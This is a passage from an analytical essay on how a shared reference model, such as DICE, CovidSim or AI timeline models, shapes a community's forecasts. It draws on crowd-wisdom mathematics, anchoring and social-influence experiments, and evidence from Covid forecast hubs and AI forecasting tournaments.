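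| DICE | Warming follows emissions too slowly | Module | DICE-2023 adopted new climate equations |
| DICE | Damage curve has no tipping points | Parameter | DICE-2023 raised the damage coefficient |
| DICE | Warming may slow economic growth | Set aside | Other researchers added it, but DICE-2023 did not |
| DICE | Nobody knows the odds of catastrophe | Set aside | Modellers took only Weitzman's steeper curve |
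| Official US SCC | Little evidence behind the damage equations | Replacement | The EPA used new damage estimates in 2023 |
| CovidSim | No contact tracing | Module | The team added tracing by app in spring 2020 |
| CovidSim | No care homes | Module | The team added them in May 2020 |
| CovidSim | People change their behaviour unprompted | Parameter | SirCovid used a contact rate that varies over time |
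| CovidSim | Ignores the harms of the policies | Set aside | A separate model, Daedalus, covers economic output |
| Bio Anchors | Brains are a poor guide to AI | Replacement | Later models estimated the requirement in other ways |
| Bio Anchors | Progress depends on investment and on AI itself | Module | Davidson added both in 2023 |
| Bio Anchors | New methods will break smooth trends | Parameter | Defenders counted them as better algorithms |
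| AI 2027 | Speed-up formula lacks diminishing returns | Module | The December 2025 model included them |
| AI 2027 | Accelerating curve largely fixes the date | Parameter, then replacement | It became a setting, then other methods got most of the weight |
| AI 2027 | Too many parts for the data | Set aside | The model grew, and Kwa built a smaller one |

Of the 19 objections, five became parameters, nine led to a new module or a replacement, and six were set aside. One objection is counted twice because it first became a parameter and later led to a change of method. Structural objections therefore turn into parameters less often than the pattern in option pricing suggests. These cases are well documented and their critics were persistent, so objections to less prominent models may fare worse.

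Most of the objections that led to modules concerned a missing part that someone could already describe in equations or had data on. FAIR's developers had built a suitable carbon cycle before Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) adapted it for DICE-2023 in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*. Imperial's epidemiologists could add care homes within about two months because they could see from the deaths there how the infection spread.

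Most of the objections that modellers set aside were harder to act on than those they accepted. Weitzman wanted them to admit that they did not know a probability, and titotal wanted fewer parts in a model whose developers thought every part was necessary. The main exception is damage to economic growth, which Barrage and Nordhaus left out even though the equations existed and several studies had used them. The ease of building a module therefore does not explain every choice they made.

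## What a shared model does to a community's forecasts

A community can neglect a sound objection to its reference model and still forecast better than it would without the model. If damage to economic growth matters as much as Dietz and Stern thought, DICE-2023 users start from a figure that is too low, but some of them might otherwise have started from a worse one. Whether the model improves forecasts depends on how its error compares with the errors it replaces.

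### The error of a crowd

Suppose three forecasters predict that something will happen in 2030, 2045 and 2060, and it happens in 2035. They are wrong by 5, 10 and 25 years, so their average squared error is (25 + 100 + 625) / 3, or 250. Their average forecast is 2045, which is ten years late, so the squared error of the crowd is only 100. The gap of 150 is exactly the spread of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from 2045. This holds for any set of forecasts:

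(*x̄* − *T*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *T*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

*T* is the true value, *xᵢ* is each person's forecast and *x̄* is the average forecast. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to groups of AI forecasters, credits it to Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, and notes that similar results hold for other ways of scoring forecasts. The social scientist Scott Page called the identity the diversity prediction theorem.

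Now suppose that a reference model gives a date and each forecaster moves halfway towards it. The table shows the results for model dates of 2050 and 2040.

| Model's date | Forecasts | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2030, 2045, 2060 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 2050 | 2040, 2047.5, 2055 | 193.75 | 37.5 | 156.25 |
| 2040 | 2035, 2042.5, 2050 | 93.75 | 37.5 | 56.25 |

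With a model date of 2040, both the individual forecasts and the crowd's forecast improve. With a model date of 2050, the individual forecasts improve on average but the crowd's gets worse, because the forecaster who said 2030 no longer balances the other two. The range of forecasts also narrows from 2030–2060 to 2040–2055, which excludes the true date, so anyone who took the range as a measure of the community's uncertainty would be misled.

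The model's date of 2050 was 15 years too late, slightly better than the typical forecaster's error of about 16 years (the square root of 250). A community can therefore adopt a model that beats its typical member and end up with a worse collective forecast. The crowd's average of 2045 was 10 years too late. To improve it, the model's date had to be less than 10 years too late or less than 30 years too early, which means between 2005 and 2045. Dates from 2046 to 2054 would have improved individual forecasts but worsened the average, and later dates would have worsened both.

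The appendix to *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) rewrites the identity so that the change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in the spread. In the 2050 example, this is −56.25 = 56.25 − 112.5. Forecasters who checked their own records would find, on average, that the model had helped them, but none could see from their own record that the crowd's average forecast had become less accurate.

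### Why a wide spread is not enough

More disagreement does not necessarily improve a community's forecast, because a wider spread usually comes with larger individual errors. If the third forecaster had said 2090 instead of 2060, the spread would have risen from 150 to 650, and the crowd's squared error from 100 to 400. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page on these grounds for a similar argument in favour of disagreement. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) adds that the identity guarantees only that the crowd's squared error is no larger than the average of its members' squared errors, so most members may still do better than the crowd.

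What matters is whether people's errors cancel out, and a shared model can stop them from doing so. Suppose each of *N* forecasters makes errors that average zero over many questions, with a typical squared error of σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The crowd's expected squared error is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *N*)

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the squared error to 1 per cent of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 50.5 per cent, about what two independent forecasters would achieve, and adding more people barely helps. SPI-M's modelling groups had this problem in March 2020 because they shared the data from Wuhan.

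### Numbers people see first

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the number 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

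Anchoring has survived later tests better than many findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten of the effects replicated consistently. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists this as a successful replication of an anchoring study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman. On one question, people who first read that Chicago had more than 200,000 residents guessed about 1 million on average, while those who read that it had fewer than 5 million guessed 3 million.

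*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results on anchoring. On average, the estimates of people who saw high numbers and people who saw low numbers differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the gap remained large after corrections for journals' preference for positive findings. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random or when people had incentives to be accurate, so the wheel of fortune experiment may be one of the less reliable demonstrations. The weaker effect of random numbers gives forecasters little protection, because a respected model's output doesn't look random.

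These experiments show that a number can influence people's judgement even when it is uninformative. They are much weaker evidence on whether forecasters give too much weight to an informative number. Moving towards a random number is a mistake, but somebody who has never calculated the social cost of carbon could sensibly move some way towards DICE's estimate. Forecasts could therefore cluster around a model because of anchoring or because forecasters learn from it.

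### Estimates that other people can see

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens to a whole group when its members see each other's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six facts, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and paid them for answers close to the truth. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. They saw no one else's answers for two questions, the group's average after each round for another two, and everyone's estimates for the remaining two.

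Seeing either the average or all the estimates made the answers converge sharply, but the crowd's error hardly changed. The researchers also scored how centrally the truth lay among the 12 estimates, from 0 if it was outside their range to 6 if half the estimates were on each side of it. Social information lowered this score by about one point on average. The students also became more confident, so a decision-maker who consulted them would have found more agreement and certainty with little or no gain in accuracy.

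The group's average was sometimes a very bad guide. For the murders, the true figure was 198, but the average of the first estimates across all the groups was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high guesses, was 174. Lorenz and his colleagues judged the crowd by the geometric mean but showed students the ordinary average. Students typically guessed too low, and the researchers noticed that seeing the ordinary average raised low estimates towards the truth and slightly reduced the crowd's error in that condition.

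The study's title suggests that seeing others' estimates is harmful, but its results support this only in part. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, pointed out that if the spread shrinks while the crowd's error stays the same, then by the identity the average individual must have become more accurate. Another researcher's reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that individuals had become more accurate on average. Becker also calculated that the study had too few groups, and that groups of 12 were too small, to detect the modest improvement in crowd accuracy that his own theory predicted.

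### One person at the centre

Becker's dissertation includes a larger experiment on the same question, published as *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017). The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each group had 40 members, who gave one answer alone and then revised it twice. In the decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In the centralised groups, 39 people saw the answer of one randomly chosen person, who saw the average of theirs. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

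The table shows the error of each group's average, measured in standard deviations of the first answers.

| Type of group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The spread of answers fell by just over 40 per cent in both kinds of network, but the effect on accuracy differed. In the decentralised groups, the crowd's average improved in 12 of 13 trials and the average individual's error fell by 23 per cent, because people with better first answers changed them less and so had more influence on the result. In the centralised groups, the average moved towards the central person's first answer, whether or not that answer was accurate. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022)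 concludes that centralisation is the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

The central person did not have to be more accurate than the group to help it. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a central answer of 120 is worse than the average but still pulls it in the right direction. People who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on the next, with correlations between questions of only 0.03 to 0.04. This weak correlation probably doesn't carry over to professional forecasting, where skill and effort differ much more than they do among strangers estimating a number of sweets.

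A community with a reference model resembles the centralised groups in the experiment. Many people look at the same number and may have no other source, and the model's builders see some of their reactions before the next version. But the participants did not know that everyone else was looking at the same person's answer, whereas climate economists know where the official social cost of carbon comes from and can take that into account. The researchers who underestimated the average in their own literature may not have done so.

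Some evidence also favours centralised groups. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including the Zurich study and Becker's. They found that central influence tended to help when the first estimates had a long tail of very high values, and to harm when the distribution was closer to a bell curve. With a long tail, a few very high guesses distort the average, and a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them.

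Suppose five forecasters expect an event in 5, 8, 12, 15 and 110 years, and it happens in 10. Their average is 30, which is 20 years out. Now suppose the group instead gives a third of the weight to one forecaster, chosen at random, and two thirds to that average. If any of the first four is chosen, the group's forecast falls to between 21.7 and 25 years. If the fifth is chosen, it rises to 56.7. Concentrating influence this way makes the forecast more accurate four times out of five, but raises its expected squared error from 400 to 579 because the error in the fifth case is so large.

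Almaatouq and his colleagues mainly measured, in theory, how often the centralised group wins, and they warned that other measures could favour a different structure. Published estimates of the social cost of carbon have the kind of tail they describe. Such a tail might be a reason to let one sensible model guide the field, but taking the median is simpler. In the example, the median is 12 years, an error of only two years, and nobody has to be at the centre.

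### Communities that settle too early

All these experiments last less than an hour, and none requires participants to collect new evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when people do collect evidence, using computer simulations of scientists who choose between two methods. The scientists know how well the old method works, but they can learn that the new one is slightly better only by trying it. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, sees the results, and shares them with some of the others.

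In Zollman's simulations, communities where everyone shared results with everyone else reached agreement faster than communities where each scientist heard from only a few neighbours, but they settled on the worse method more often. A run of bad luck with the new method could lead everyone to stop trying it at once, so nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

In a simplified example, an old treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures 55 per cent. Five teams each try the new treatment on ten patients, and each team gives up on it if it cures fewer than half. A team working alone has a 26 per cent chance of giving up, so the chance that all five do is about 0.1 per cent. If the teams pool their 50 patients and decide together by the same rule, the chance that all five give up is about 20 per cent. Pooling makes each team slightly more likely to choose correctly,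 but it makes all five about 160 times as likely to give up together.

Zollman thought this might explain why doctors took so long to accept that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach samples, and most researchers dropped the idea until the 1980s. Zollman also found that scientists with stubborn initial opinions could protect a fully connected community, since some of them kept testing the unpopular method. Later simulations by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that sharing less helps only in hard cases, where communities are small, data are scarce and methods differ only slightly, and that sharing everything is better otherwise.

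Long-range forecasting often looks like one of these hard cases, because evidence is scarce and rival models can seem about equally plausible for years. If so, a reference model would do the most harm by stopping people from building and testing alternatives, even if its estimate were close to right. The simulations show how this could happen but not whether it does. Climate economists published many variants of DICE, which suggests a default model doesn't always stop people from experimenting.

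### Error bars in physics

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012, reprinted from 1986) compared old measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light with the much more precise values known later. It found that physicists had consistently reported uncertainties that were too small.

In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,796 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. Over the next twelve years several teams published lower values, most of them between 299,768 and 299,776, and in 1941 he recommended 299,776, with the same error. The modern value is 299,792.458. The second recommendation was off by about four times its stated error, and it was less accurate than the first even though it was based on more measurements.

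One explanation is that physicists look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value than when it agrees. Another is that several of the teams used the same kind of device to interrupt the light, which may have introduced the same error. It is hard to separate these explanations using the historical record, but in both cases the measurements were less independent than they looked. The recommended value also didn't come from a model like DICE. The case shows that experts who share a reference value can be badly calibrated, but it doesn't show that they would have been better calibrated without one.

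### Forecasts that somebody scored every week

The best field evidence on combining models comes from Covid-19. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups in a common format and published a combined forecast alongside them. When researchers compared the forecasts of deaths with actual deaths up to October 2021, the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Of the 27 models with regular enough forecasts to score, only two-thirds beat a simple baseline, and their relative performance changed a good deal between places and periods.

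A European hub covering 32 countries had similar results. Its combined forecast scored better than 83 per cent of the participating models on cases and 91 per cent on deaths. The organisers also found that the median of the models' forecasts worked better than the average, since a single extreme forecast cannot move a median very far.

The hubs gave every team a combined forecast to refer to each week, while many teams kept their own equations and data. This seems to preserve much of the benefit of disagreement while giving officials one number to use. Choosing a single model early on is risky because a model that did well in one wave could do badly in the next.

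However, the hubs mostly scored forecasts a few weeks ahead, and forecasts further ahead were less accurate. A team whose model performed badly could see this within a month and change it. Climate economists and AI forecasters cannot get feedback as quickly, so their models could share an error for years before anyone could detect it from the scores. The hubs also had no comparison group in which every team used the same model, so their results show that combining many models worked well, but not how much less accurate the forecasts would have been with a single reference model.

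### How far AI forecasters agree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records argued in teams for several months. The two groups barely converged on the long-term risks. The typical expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the typical skilled forecaster at about 0.4 per cent. Exchanging arguments doesn't always bring people's estimates closer together, whereas the estimates in Zurich converged when people exchanged only numbers.

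In 2025 the institute scored some of the shorter-term forecasts. The skilled forecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it that July. AI also exceeded most forecasts on several other tests. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes miss, but several misses in the same direction suggest a shared error. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, and Cotra's report, the reference model of the time, had underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. It is hard to tell whether the model influenced the forecasters or everyone drew the same lesson from the same history.

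The institute also began a longer panel in 2025 that repeatedly asks the same experts about AI. Early results showed that the experts disagreed widely, but with little systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. This suggests that no single model dominates expert opinion as a whole. The results are less informative about the smaller community that reads timeline models closely, where the 2022 survey of deference found that people most often named Cotra or themselves.

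Forecasters can disagree widely and still depend on the same model. Twenty people could each choose a different rate of acceleration in the AI Futures Model and get twenty different dates, but all the dates would share any error in the model's equations. To find out how much a panel depends on one model, researchers would need to ask its members what date they expect, which models they have used, and what they believed before using them.

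### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared a community's calibration with and without a reference model. The most direct test would be to give the model to half of a large group of forecasters, withhold it from the others, and score both halves on questions with known answers. Suppose that events given a 70 per cent chance happened 70 per cent of the time in one group's forecasts and 60 per cent in the other's. Distinguishing this gap from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 180 such questions for each group, and more if the questions were related.

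Comparing forecasts with outcomes is feasible for epidemics and perhaps for near-term AI progress, but not for the social cost of carbon, which nobody can observe. It would also be hard to keep a comparison group from seeing a famous model. Researchers could instead compare forecasts from before and after a model's publication, but new evidence usually arrives over the same period. People who changed their AI timelines after April 2025 had read or heard about AI 2027, but they had also seen a new generation of AI systems.

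Tversky and Kahneman came closest to a test of this kind in their 1974 paper, though only with individuals and general knowledge. They asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing. For each, the group gave a high value that the true figure had only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding and a low value that it had only a 10 per cent chance of falling below. The outcomes given a 10 per cent chance happened 24 per cent of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged how likely the true figure was to lie beyond each one. They put the chance at 34 per cent on average, against a true rate of 26 per cent, so they were slightly too cautious. If professional forecasters behave the same way, a reference model might improve their calibration by giving them someone else's number to judge, provided they are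 asked how likely it is to be wrong.
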